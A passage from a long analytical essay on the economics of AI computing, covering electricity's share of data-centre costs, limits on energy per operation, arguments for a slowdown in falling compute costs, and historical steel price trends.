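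*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1-gigawatt AI campus costs $41 billion in 2026, about two thirds of it for computing equipment. If that equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts twenty, the campus costs about $6.2 billion a year before electricity. At 75% load it uses 6.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $390 million to $580 million at the 2026 prices above, or 6% to 9% of the total. If the owner also pays 10% interest on the $41 billion, electricity's share falls to between 4% and 6%.

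| Estimate | What the total includes | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, A100 | Rent | about 10% |
| Ho and colleagues, H100 | Chip and its own electricity | 9% |
| Cottier and colleagues | Chips, servers, network, energy | 9% on average |
| Cottier and colleagues | The same, plus experiments and staff | 2–6% |
| Colossus, 2025 | Hardware and energy | 9% |
| Worked example | All terms of the identity | just under 10% |
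| Epoch AI, 1-gigawatt model | All costs of ownership | about 7% |
| 1-gigawatt campus, 2026 | Equipment, buildings, energy | 6–9% |

Electricity costs are much larger relative to a chip's production cost than to its price. In CSET's 2020 model, the electricity used by a 7 nm or 5 nm AI chip cost more than the chip's production within two years. For chips from much older process nodes, such as 90 nm, electricity cost several times as much as production. Chips from old factories can therefore be too expensive to run even if they are cheap to buy.

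The chip in the worked example has to run for nearly five years before its electricity costs as much as its fabrication. Much of the difference from CSET's result probably comes from memory and packaging, which now make up most of the fabrication cost. The two processor dies in a B200 cost only about $900, which is what the example chip's electricity costs over about nine months.

### Power equipment and waiting for a connection

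The electricity bill leaves out much of what a data centre spends on power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an Investing.com article on an estimate by the research firm Bernstein, attributes about 6% of construction cost to generators and turbines, 5% to transformers, and 4% to the batteries and electronics that bridge short power cuts. The article's figures imply a total of $30 billion to $35 billion per gigawatt, so this equipment costs around $5 billion. Spread over twenty years, that is $250 million a year, about half as much as the electricity. Adding it to the bill would raise power's share of the 2026 campus's cost from 6–9% to 10–12%.

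In the identity, this equipment belongs to S, not to the electricity term. The distinction matters most when a data centre generates its own power, because part of the electricity price then becomes a capital cost. The 2026 price range above includes fuel and maintenance for on-site generators, but not their purchase. At $2 billion per gigawatt, repaid over twenty years at 10% interest, generators would add about 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, so an owner who reports a fuel cost of 5 cents could be paying more than 8 cents in total.

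Many developers are choosing to generate their own power, mainly to save time. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) explains that limited grid capacity is delaying new connections in the United States and Europe, and that an owner can earn a great deal by starting early.

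Once the chips have arrived, each month of delay costs the 2026 campus about $450 million in lost equipment value, nearly as much as it spends on electricity in a year. Paying an extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for five years would cost $1.6 billion, which is worth paying to start about four months sooner, even before counting the revenue from those months. A shortage of power can therefore be very expensive even though electricity is a small part of the cost. Pilz and colleagues expected power to limit the growth of the largest AI systems before chips or money did.

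Delays appear in the identity as a shorter useful life or lower utilisation, not as a higher p. A forecaster should treat them like scarcity rents, because they can disappear once supply catches up and are therefore weak evidence of what an operation will cost in the long run.

Electricity prices also face upward pressure. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that total wholesale power costs in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 US states, were $56.7 billion so far in 2026, up 46%. Because this is a total bill, part of the rise may reflect higher consumption. Even if the electricity price in the worked example rose by 46%, the cost of 10¹⁸ operations would go from 42 to about 44 cents. Data centres may also have to pay for more of the grid. Patel (2026), in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, describes efforts by Congress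 and the White House to stop them from shifting grid costs onto other customers.

### Is electricity's share growing?

Electricity's share rises only if hardware cost per operation falls faster than electricity cost per operation. A forecaster could compare the growth of FLOP/s per dollar with that of FLOP/s per watt, but there is a shortcut. Speed appears in both and cancels:

**Electricity cost / hardware cost = watts per dollar of hardware × hours of use × electricity price**

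Here, watts means the average power draw, including overheads. If load, overheads, service life and the electricity price stay the same, electricity's share depends only on watts per dollar, not on the number format.

Electricity's share of cost appears to be rising, based on the figures that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give for Nvidia's eight-GPU systems. From the V100 system to the H100 system, FLOP/s per dollar rose about 8.4-fold but FLOP/s per watt rose only about 4.8-fold, so the cost of electricity relative to hardware rose about 1.7-fold. The last column below assumes five years of use, 75% load, a cooling overhead factor of 1.25 and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

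| System | Price (2023 dollars) | Maximum power | Watts per $1,000 | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2017 | $183,000 | 3.5 kW | 19 | 6% |
| A100, 2020 | $226,000 | 6.5 kW | 29 | 9% |
| H100, 2023 | $349,000 | 11 kW | 32 | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came in the first three years.

A longer series that includes newer chips gives the opposite result. Del Sozzo and colleagues selected the best-performing Nvidia data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025, ending with the B300. The price of these chips rose 22.7% a year, before adjusting for inflation, while their rated power rose only 8.6% a year, from 171 to 1,100 watts. Watts per dollar therefore fell by about 11% a year, or about 9% after inflation, so by this measure electricity's share has been shrinking.

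Prices and power ratings for individual chips help reconcile the two results. The prices of the first four chips below come from Cottier and colleagues and are not adjusted for inflation. The power ratings come from Nvidia.

| Chip | Price | Rated power | Watts per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80, 2014 | $5,000 | 300 W | 60 |
| P100, 2016 | $5,699 | 250 W | 44 |
| V100, 2018 | $11,458 | 300 W | 26 |
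| A100, 2020 | $15,000 | 400 W | 27 |
| H100, 2023 | $30,000 | 700 W | 23 |
| B200, 2024 | $30,000–40,000 | about 1,000 W | 25–33 |

In the series that starts in 2007, watts per dollar fell steeply until 2018, as Nvidia turned graphics hardware into an expensive product for AI, and has hardly changed since. Adjusting for inflation would turn the flat period into a slight rise. In the eight-GPU systems, watts per dollar rose after 2017, mainly because the maximum power draw of the rest of the server increased from about 140 watts per GPU in the V100 system to about 680 in the H100 system.

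Watts per dollar of hardware also changed little in larger systems. Pilz and colleagues studied the ten leading AI supercomputers at each point between 2019 and 2025. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year (90% interval 1.8 to 2.1) and power needs grew 2.0-fold (1.6 to 2.2), so watts per dollar may have risen or fallen. Colossus needed 43 watts per $1,000 of hardware. The 2026 campus needs about 37 watts per $1,000 of computing equipment, but the two estimates come from different sources and may not count the same items.

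Electricity's share has therefore been roughly stable for the past several years, at a little under a tenth of hardware and energy costs. This fits Epoch AI's finding that operations per watt and operations per dollar have improved at about the same rate. People who expect the share to grow are predicting a break from the recent trend.

Such a change could come from lower chip prices. If the seller's remaining profit in the worked example disappeared, electricity's share would rise from just under 10% to 14% without any change in power use. Companies that design their own chips are already closer to that position because they pay a smaller markup. The memory price increases expected for 2027 will lower electricity's share by making hardware more expensive.

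Designers can also respond to expensive electricity by lowering a chip's clock speed. The chip can then run at a lower voltage and use less energy per operation, but its owner needs more chips to do the same work in the same time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect designers to make this trade if energy begins to dominate costs, and think it could improve energy efficiency by a factor of two or more. Today, hardware costs about ten times as much as electricity, so owners have good reason to run their chips fast.

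### How quickly energy per operation has fallen

If hardware does become much cheaper, the cost of an operation will depend more on energy efficiency. Efficiency, measured in operations per joule, doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 but only every 2.7 years after that, according to the studies that Ho and colleagues cite.

| Source | Hardware and measure | Period | Growth in operations per joule, per year |
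|---|---|---|---|
| Studies cited by Ho and colleagues | Computers | 1946–2000 | 59% |
| Studies cited by Ho and colleagues | Computers | after 2000 | 29% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | V100 to A100 systems, 16-bit | 2017–2020 | 39% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | A100 to H100 systems, 16-bit | 2020–2023 | 22% |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 34% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Best Nvidia GPU of each year, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 55% |

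The 55% rate is the least useful of these for a forecast. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the early years. Their trend therefore includes both the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and the introduction of tensor cores, neither of which can happen again at 16 bits. Some of the 39% gain from the V100 to the A100 also came from counting operations that the A100 skips because they involve zeros.

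Efficiency improved more slowly in the latest step, from about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule on an H100 to about 2.3 × 10¹² on a B300. That is a 1.6-fold gain in roughly three years, or 17% a year. Developers who can use 4-bit numbers gained far more, because the B300 performs 1.4 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second, or 1.3 × 10¹³ per joule.

Better buildings can't save much more electricity. Pilz and colleagues attribute almost all the improvement in AI supercomputers' energy efficiency to new chips, since the cooling overhead, k, was already close to its ideal value of 1. Cutting k from 1.2 to 1 would give a one-time saving of a sixth of the electricity.

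### How far energy per operation can fall

Nearly all of today's processors use CMOS technology, in which transistors act as electrical switches. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient such chips could become by finding the smallest plausible value for each main source of energy loss. They did this for operations on 4-bit numbers, which need the least energy.

**Switching.** To turn a transistor on, the chip charges a small electrode called the gate. When the transistor turns off, an ordinary chip loses that energy as heat. The absolute minimum comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

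**E = k_B × T × ln 2**

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A switch that used so little energy would make constant errors, because random heat would flip it. Reliable operation takes 10 to 100 times more, and Ho and colleagues allowed for 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

The estimated range is 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation. The lower limit comes from a simple 4-bit multiplier, which has about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth change state at a time. The upper limit is higher because real chips also need circuits to control the arithmetic.

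**Wiring.** A signal also has to charge the wire that carries it. The energy per operation is

**E = c × L × N × V²**

where c is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge it stores for each volt), L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage. Smaller transistors shorten the wires, but capacitance per metre has barely changed in over a decade. Lowering the voltage helps most, because the energy depends on its square. Going from 0.7 volts, about today's level, to 0.2 volts would reduce wiring losses 12-fold.

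**Leakage.** A transistor lets a little current through even when it is off, which makes low voltages difficult. At room temperature, changing the current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts, so a smaller voltage leaves less difference between on and off. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum for a working switch, the on-current would be only about four times the off-current. In test circuits, the extra leakage cancels the savings from lower voltage below about 0.2 volts, and some researchers think practical chips need 0.5 volts. Cooling would lower the 60-millivolt limit in proportion to the chip's absolute temperature, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider liquid helium cooling far too expensive.

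At a sensible voltage, leakage is a small loss. A chip with as many transistors as the H100 would leak about 520 watts if they were of an older type, but modern designs, which wrap the gate around a raised fin of silicon, could reduce this to about a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues therefore left leakage out of their final sum.

They drew random values from the ranges for switching and wiring, and added the two losses. The geometric mean of the results is a ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The midpoints of the ranges give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each for switching and wiring, so improving only one would at most roughly double the total efficiency.

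The estimate of the ceiling has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, so the ceiling could easily be as low as 10¹⁵ or as high as 2 × 10¹⁶.

How far today's chips are from the efficiency ceiling also depends on how one converts between number formats. Ho and colleagues assumed that the ideal energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation would use as much energy as sixteen 4-bit ones. Under that assumption, the H100 was about 207-fold below the ceiling.

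| Comparison | Chip, operations per joule | Ceiling, operations per joule | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207-fold |
| B300, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 130-fold |
| B300, 4-bit | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 370-fold |

At the 34% annual growth of recent AI supercomputers, a 130-fold gain would take 17 years and a 370-fold gain 20 years. If the true ceiling is five times lower, the remaining 16-bit gain is 26-fold and would take 11 years. At the 17% rate of the latest chips, the 130-fold gain would take about 31 years. So physical limits are unlikely to stop progress in the next decade, though progress may slow well before chips reach them.

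Engineers may also never get close to the ceiling, because the estimate assumes short wires inside the arithmetic unit and ignores the energy needed to fetch data from memory. Fetching one bit from DRAM takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, more than 30 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. A chip has to reuse each 16-bit number hundreds of times before the arithmetic uses more energy than the fetch. Reuse is limited when a language model answers one user at a time, so making only the arithmetic more efficient would reduce the electricity bill very little.

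A different kind of hardware could exceed the ceiling. Reversible circuits, for example, recover the energy stored in gates and wires instead of turning it into heat, and they can avoid Landauer's bound, which applies only to operations that erase information. They would require substantial chip redesign. Ho and colleagues also excluded optical links, analogue circuits and chips that compute inside their memory. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that the transistor would be replaced soon, noting that researchers were aiming for twofold improvements even from the candidates in their laboratories.

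Cheaper electricity would reduce the cost of an operation without better chips, but probably not by orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that even if fusion plants produced free energy, customers would still pay for transmission lines, local distribution and the cabling inside the data centre.

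## Recombining the parts and testing the case for a slowdown

Physics limits how far the energy per operation can fall, but electricity is only about a tenth of what an operation costs today. A forecaster has to recombine the separate trends to see how much such a limit matters.

### How separate trends combine

Suppose that the total cost C is a sum of components, and that component i costs cᵢ today and falls at its own constant rate rᵢ:

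**C(t) = Σ cᵢ × e^(−rᵢt)**

Differentiating and dividing by C gives the rate R at which the total falls:

**R(t) = −C′(t) / C(t) = Σ sᵢ(t) × rᵢ**

Here sᵢ(t) is component i's share of the total cost at time t. The total falls at the average of the components' rates, weighted by these shares. If 90% of the cost falls by 25% a year and 10% falls by 5% a year, the total falls by 23% in the first year.

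The shares then change. A component that falls faster than the average loses share, and one that falls more slowly gains it, at the rate sᵢ′ = sᵢ(R − rᵢ). Differentiating R and substituting this expression gives

**R′(t) = Σ rᵢ × sᵢ × (R − rᵢ) = −Σ sᵢ × (rᵢ − R)²**

The last sum is the cost-weighted variance of the rates. A variance can't be negative, so R can only fall or stay the same, and it moves towards the rate of the component whose cost falls most slowly. R changes quickly when the rates differ widely and stays constant if they are equal. Fitting a constant rate of decline to such a total will therefore predict costs that are too low.

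### The cost floor

In the extreme case, one component with share s does not fall at all. If everything else becomes x times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of

**1 / (s + (1 − s) / x)**

As x grows, this approaches 1/s, which sets the cost floor. Programmers know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. *Parallel Performance Basics*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Systems, uses the example of a program that takes 10 seconds on one processor core and can divide 90% of its work among several. The other 10% takes one second however many cores the computer has, so the program can never run more than ten times as fast as on one core.

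We assume that hardware makes up 90% of the cost of AI computation and electricity 10%, close to the shares in the worked example. "Hardware" here means everything except electricity, including design and the seller's profit.

| Fall in hardware cost | Fall in total, electricity unchanged | Electricity's share | Fall in total, electricity ten times cheaper | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
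| 10-fold | 5.3-fold | 53% | 10-fold | 10% |
| 100-fold | 9.2-fold | 92% | 53-fold | 53% |
| 1,000-fold | 9.9-fold | 99% | 92-fold | 92% |

If hardware cost alone falls 100-fold, the total cost falls 9.2-fold, and electricity makes up 92% of what remains. Another tenfold fall in hardware cost would then reduce the total by only about 7%.

The floor depends on energy's starting share of the total cost. If that share is 7%, as theCUBE Research reports from Epoch AI's data centre model, the total could fall 14-fold rather than tenfold. Splitting Infinity puts energy at 5% to 10% of data centre costs, which would allow a 10- to 20-fold fall.

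### When electricity would overtake hardware

Energy per operation has not stopped falling, so the more realistic case has both parts falling at different rates. Hardware starts out nine times as expensive as electricity. If operations per hardware dollar grow at a yearly rate h and operations per joule at a yearly rate e, and the electricity price stays constant, the two costs become equal after

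**t = ln 9 / ln((1 + h) / (1 + e)) years**

The table sets h at 33% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for GPUs from 2006 to 2021. For e, it uses a complete halt and three rates from the previous section.

| Growth in operations per joule | Years until the costs are equal | Fall in total cost after 20 years | Electricity's share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 10-fold | 97% |
| 17% (H100 to B300) | 17 | 136-fold | 59% |
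| 29% (computers since 2000) | 72 | 277-fold | 17% |
| 34% (AI supercomputers, 2019–2025) | never | 304-fold | 9% |

Hardware cost alone falls 300-fold in those 20 years. Even if energy efficiency improves at the slow 17% rate, total cost falls by almost half that factor. A severe slowdown would therefore require energy efficiency to nearly stop improving, not just to improve more slowly than price. That might happen towards the end of such a period, because the rates in the last two rows would improve efficiency 163-fold and 348-fold, while Ho and colleagues' ceiling leaves room for only about 130-fold at 16 bits.

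In the worked example, electricity costs about as much as fabricating the chip. Electricity would therefore cost as much as the hardware only if the combined cost of the chip, servers, network and building fell to what fabrication alone costs now.

### Other costs that depend on power

Energy per operation affects the cost of the data centre as well as the cost of electricity, because builders size cooling, power equipment and floor space largely by the watts they must support. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, each operation would keep needing the same amount of this infrastructure, and the infrastructure cost per operation would fall only if construction became cheaper.

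That makes the floor higher than the electricity bill suggests. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a forum post, puts the infrastructure of a 1-gigawatt site at $10 billion to $15 billion, or $1 billion to $2 billion a year over its life. The whole site costs $9 billion to $11 billion a year. Adding roughly $0.5 billion for electricity, in line with the 2026 campus described earlier, brings the power-related share to 17% to 23%. If power-related costs did not fall, the total could fall at most about four- to sixfold.

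The post lists $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion a year for electricity and maintenance together. Most of that is presumably maintenance, which depends more on the number of machines than on their power draw. Counting all of it would lower the limit to about threefold.

### The argument premise by premise

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the fullest case for a slowdown. They asked whether AI could do most human work as cheaply as people do by 2043, and estimated that this would require a combined gain of about 100,000-fold from better hardware and more efficient AI models. Their argument about hardware has four premises.

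The first premise is that the easy reductions happen only once. For example, Nvidia raised clock speed by 40% from the A100 to the H100 but had lowered it by about 10% in the generation before, so there was no trend to extrapolate. The limits already described for short number formats, skipped zeros and cooling also support the premise. But running out of known methods is weak evidence about methods nobody has tried.

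Their second premise, that manufacturing is improving more slowly than before, has the best support. TSMC raised its theoretical transistor density by 82%, 74% and 88% in three successive steps, then forecast gains of only 30% and a little over 10% for the next two. Chips also used less of the available density. Apple's phone processors reached 91% to 99% of the theoretical figure on three earlier nodes, but 78% at 5 nm. Since then the real cost of a leading-edge transistor has stayed roughly flat, and high-bandwidth memory has become more expensive per gigabyte.

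The third premise is that electricity will dominate the cost if hardware becomes at least 100 times cheaper. The arithmetic is correct as long as energy per operation falls much less. So far, though, electricity's share of the cost has stayed at a little under a tenth. It may have risen slightly in Epoch AI's data centre model, where the yearly cost per megawatt fell from $10.8 million to $8.5 million in the latest version. If energy cost $600,000 per megawatt in both versions, its share rose from 5.5% to 7%. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI also changed the size of the modelled data centre and its servers. Within the chip module, memory has become the largest cost, as Epoch AI's estimates showed.

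Finally, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders hold that electricity costs are harder to reduce than hardware costs because physical laws limit the savings. The data up to 2026 do not show this yet. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years. In 2026, Epoch AI still put the improvement at roughly 40% a year, close to the growth rate of operations per dollar.

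Recent chip generations don't show a steady deceleration either. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog summary of SemiAnalysis data, gives a 47% gain in 8-bit operations per watt from the H100's generation to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. If each step took two years, the yearly rate rose from 21% to 35%. These figures are second-hand, and Rubin's presumably comes from its specifications rather than from working data centres. The 16-bit gain from the H100 to the B300 was 17% a year, which fits the case for a slowdown better.

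The premises are also in tension. If slower progress in manufacturing keeps hardware expensive, electricity will never dominate the total cost. The total would still fall more slowly than it used to, because hardware costs would. The argument is therefore strongest when it presents slower hardware progress and a growing share for electricity as alternatives, either of which would slow the decline. The cost of an operation can keep falling at its past rate only if hardware and energy both keep improving, so a reply that covers only one of them is incomplete.

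### Running chips more slowly

The two parts are not independent, because designers can save electricity by running chips more slowly and using more of them. The energy to switch a transistor is proportional to the square of the voltage, and over a moderate range the clock speed a chip can sustain is roughly proportional to the voltage. Call today's clock speed 1. At speed f, the chip does f times as many operations over its life, and each uses f² times as much energy:

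**Cost per operation = H / f + E × f²**

H and E are today's hardware and electricity costs per operation, and f is the chip's speed relative to today's. Setting the derivative of the total cost, H / f + E × f², to zero shows that it is lowest when H / f = 2E × f², so hardware costs twice as much as electricity. If designers could choose any speed, they would therefore never let electricity exceed a third of the total, however cheap hardware became.

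With H at 90% and E at 10%, the cheapest speed is 1.65 times today's. Chips do not run that fast because they would produce too much heat. Designers therefore have no reason to slow today's AI chips to save on electricity, but they would if hardware became much cheaper. Nvidia already makes a similar trade in laptops, which often contain the same dies as desktop graphics cards but run them slower and at much lower power.

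The minimum voltage limits this trade. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.5 volts, which may be the practical minimum, would halve the energy per operation and cut the speed to about 71% of its current level. If hardware then became 100 times cheaper, the total cost would fall 16-fold instead of 9.2-fold, and electricity would make up 80% of what remained. Speed usually falls faster than voltage at low voltages, but even if speed halved, the total cost would fall about 14-fold.

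The trade-off therefore roughly doubles the possible fall in cost, from 10-fold to 20-fold, but it can do so only once. This matches Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own estimate. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a slower processor does not reduce the energy needed to fetch data from memory.

### Progress from new sources

A second reply is that the long decline in cost came largely from one-off gains. Faster clocks contributed until the mid-2000s and cheaper transistors until about 28 nm. Chips with thousands of small processing units came later, followed by tensor cores and short number formats. Rahman's analysis for Epoch AI, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed had grown 36% a year through denser chips and specialised design, and that new formats and tensor cores had added further gains. At any point, an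 observer could have shown that each method then in use would run out.

The component sum supports this reply. If each component's cost fell at a constant rate, the decline in total cost could never speed up. But growth in price-performance more than doubled after the 1970s, so the components' rates must have changed. The total's drift towards the slowest component's rate is therefore a tendency that new methods can reverse.

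Something similar happened on a small scale after Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote. Epoch AI found that AI chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and that chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still lists 49% a year as the current rate. Extrapolating the near-standstill of early 2024 would have missed the jump that followed.

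However, much of that jump came from 4-bit arithmetic and a lower markup, which can add little more. In 2025 an H100 or H200 sold for about $26,000 by Epoch AI's figures, which is 7.5 times the H200's production cost. The B200 sells for 4.7 to 6.3 times its production cost. From the older chips to the B200, the price of a 16-bit operation fell by roughly a third to a half, while its fabrication cost fell by less than a fifth. Nvidia can't keep lowering its markup, so the fall in fabrication cost is a better guide to future price declines.

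Splitting Infinity predicts that innovation will move from chips to solar power, batteries, cooling and optical links as progress in semiconductors slows, then end everywhere in perhaps 30 years. Even then, costs would keep falling for a while. Owners replace chips because better ones come out, so if chips stopped improving, they could use the same hardware for decades. Other manufacturers would also catch up, which would lower margins. In the worked example, using the same chips for 20 years and eliminating manufacturers' profit would reduce the cost of 10¹⁸ operations from 42 cents to 10 cents and raise electricity's share to 40%. Interest and worn-out parts would reduce the saving, but the example shows that slower hardware progress could make electricity the dominant cost.

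### What insiders' predictions are worth

Engineers have announced the end of chip progress many times, so their latest warnings may be wrong too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied partly on such warnings. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2022 that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, had slowed from a tenfold gain every five years (58% a year) to a twofold gain (15% a year). The chief technology officer of the toolmaker ASML suspected that the generation then in development would be the last major step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that they chose quotations that suited their case, but they thought the quotations were representative.

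They also argued that executives have strong reasons to sound optimistic, which would make their pessimism more credible. This argument is less convincing for Nvidia, which benefits when customers believe that progress now depends on design rather than manufacturing.

The insiders have been right about transistors so far. Density has grown slowly since 2022, and transistors have not become cheaper. Operations per dollar kept growing anyway, so a prediction about one component should not be read as a prediction about the total. Past false alarms are a good reason to discount opinions about when progress will end, but they do not weaken evidence such as flat transistor costs or the minimum energy for a reliable switch.

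### When the hardest component sets the pace

The last reply is that designers put more effort into reducing a component of cost once it dominates the total. Nvidia has had little reason to prioritize saving electricity while hardware costs ten times as much. Other designers got more operations from each joule. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, Meta's MTIA chip performed up to 2.1 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, 50% more than the H100.

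Memory is a less encouraging example. Spending on it grew 2.6-fold in 2025, but the price per gigabyte did not fall. Limited factory space initially restricted what the money could buy. Effort may still bring the cost down, but only after several years.

How much extra effort can achieve depends on how the component connects to the rest of the design. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of this. A technology consists of n components, and its cost is the sum of theirs. Changing one component also changes the costs of others that depend on it. Engineers improve the design by trial and error:

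1. They pick a component at random.
2. They find the whole cluster that it affects, which is the component itself and its d − 1 dependents.
3. They draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. They keep the changes if the cluster's total cost has fallen, and otherwise discard them.

With one component and evenly distributed random costs, a successful attempt halves the cost on average. But the chance of success is equal to the current cost, so each improvement takes about twice as many attempts as the last. The two effects together make the cost proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. In larger clusters several costs have to come out low at once, which is much less likely. The general result is

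**cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))**

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component.

| γd | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 29% | 100 times |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 16% | 10,000 times |

McNerney and colleagues note that a fall of about 20% per doubling, as in the third row, is common in real industries.

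In most designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can improve through any cluster that contains it, most easily through the smallest one. The component whose smallest cluster is largest sets the long-run pace. McNerney and colleagues call the size of that cluster the design complexity, d*, and it replaces d in the formula.

They simulated a seven-component design in which the slowest component needed a cluster of four and the next slowest a cluster of two. The slowest gradually came to make up most of the cost. It rarely improved, but when it did, the total cost dropped sharply and the next slowest component influenced the pace for a while. The total cost therefore fell in steps, whereas it fell smoothly in a design with several equally slow components.

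A hard component therefore determines how fast the total cost falls only if it improves more slowly than the others and has had time to dominate that cost. Electricity meets neither condition yet, but it could later meet both. Energy per operation seems to be a highly connected component, because lowering the voltage affects leakage, clock speed, errors and the number of chips an owner needs, but this is only a guess about its place in the model. McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing the design complexity of real technologies with their cost histories, but did not do so.

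In the model, directing more effort at a hard component helps less than redesigning the product so that the component affects fewer others. If the engineers in the seven-component example directed every attempt at the slowest cluster instead of choosing at random, it would receive seven times as many attempts. With γ = 1 and a cluster of four components, its cost would fall by an extra factor of 7^(1/4), or 1.6, and would then fall as slowly as before. Reducing the cluster from four components to two would increase the fall in cost per doubling of attempts from 16% to 29%.

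Real engineers do better than random search, and they can change the connections between parts, which the model holds fixed. But the model also lets costs approach zero, which energy per operation in ordinary chips cannot do. Costs in the model depend on the number of attempts rather than on years, so rapid growth in attempts can hide how hard a component is to improve. Spending on AI chip components grew about 2.4-fold in 2025. If attempts grew at that pace and γd* were 4, costs would fall by 20% a year. If growth in attempts slowed to 20% a year, costs would fall by only 4% to 5% a year, even though the technology would be no harder to improve than before.

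## Comparing with the price histories of steel and electricity

The component sum predicts that a cost falls more slowly once the part that is hardest to make cheaper accounts for most of it. Steel and electricity can be used to test this prediction, because their prices fell substantially for decades and then stopped falling, and economic historians have split their costs into parts.

### Steel after Bessemer

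Until the mid-nineteenth century, steel was too expensive for most uses, and railways used wrought-iron rails. In the Bessemer process, which American mills adopted in the 1860s, air blown through molten pig iron (the crude metal from a blast furnace) burns off carbon and other impurities. This burning supplies the heat, so the step takes minutes and needs almost no extra fuel. The open-hearth furnace, which followed at the end of the 1860s, was slower but made better steel.

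Temin (1963), in *The Composition of Iron and Steel Products, 1869–1909*, reports that the price of American steel rails fell 78% between 1869 and 1889. Prices in general fell 46%, so the real price of rails fell 59%, or 4.4% a year. The price of wrought-iron bars fell 46%, the same as general prices, so the real decline in rail prices probably came from steelmaking rather than from cheaper iron. Temin adds that large firms and an import tariff let steelmakers keep their prices relatively high, so costs may have fallen further than prices.

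The decline then slowed. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that the cost of making a steel rail fell 19% between 1889 and 1902 (1.6% a year) but only 3% between 1902 and 1910 (0.4% a year), as cited in *How Did the United States Become a Net Exporter of Manufactured Goods?* (Irwin 2000). Higher productivity accounts for the whole decline in both periods, because input prices rose slightly.

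Allen's end years don't show a large swing in the price of one of those inputs, iron ore. In 1892 companies began mining the Mesabi range in Minnesota, where rich ore lay close enough to the surface to strip-mine. The price of ore fell from $5–6 a ton to $2–3 by the middle of the decade. By Irwin's figures, ore made up roughly 43% of the price of pig iron in 1890, and pig iron made up 32% of the price of rolled steel, so ore made up about 14% of the price of rolled steel. A 60% fall in the price of ore would therefore lower the price of rolled steel by about 8%. The export price of American iron and steel did fall about 10% relative to other exports between 1892 and 1898. Irwin estimates a larger effect, equal to nearly 30 years of the industry's productivity growth.

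Much of this gain soon disappeared. Mesabi ore was as easy to dig as before, but its price rose 56% between the late 1890s and 1902–1906, largely because U.S. Steel and a few other companies had bought up the deposits.

### A century without a trend

Since the 1890s the real price of steel has gone up and down without a lasting decline. Fenton's *Iron and Steel* lists American prices for hot-rolled steel bar, a plain product that has changed little. The last column below shows these prices adjusted for consumer price inflation.

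| Year | Price per 100 pounds | In 1998 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1897 | $0.99 | $19 |
| 1913 | $1.38 | $23 |
| 1929 | $1.92 | $18 |
| 1950 | $3.47 | $23 |
| 1970 | $6.98 | $29 |
| 1985 | $24.10 | $37 |
| 1998 | $18.75 | $19 |

The 1985 figure is too high because by then many buyers got discounts from the list price. The series dropped 29% at once in 1987, when the trade journal that collected the prices switched to quotes from newer, cheaper producers.

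Those producers were minimills, small plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of smelting ore. The first opened in 1965, and they undercut the older mills and took over the market for steel bar. Real prices still rose during the 1970s, because energy became expensive and union contracts raised wages automatically with inflation. Steelmaking kept improving, but the improvements did little more than offset the rising cost of inputs.

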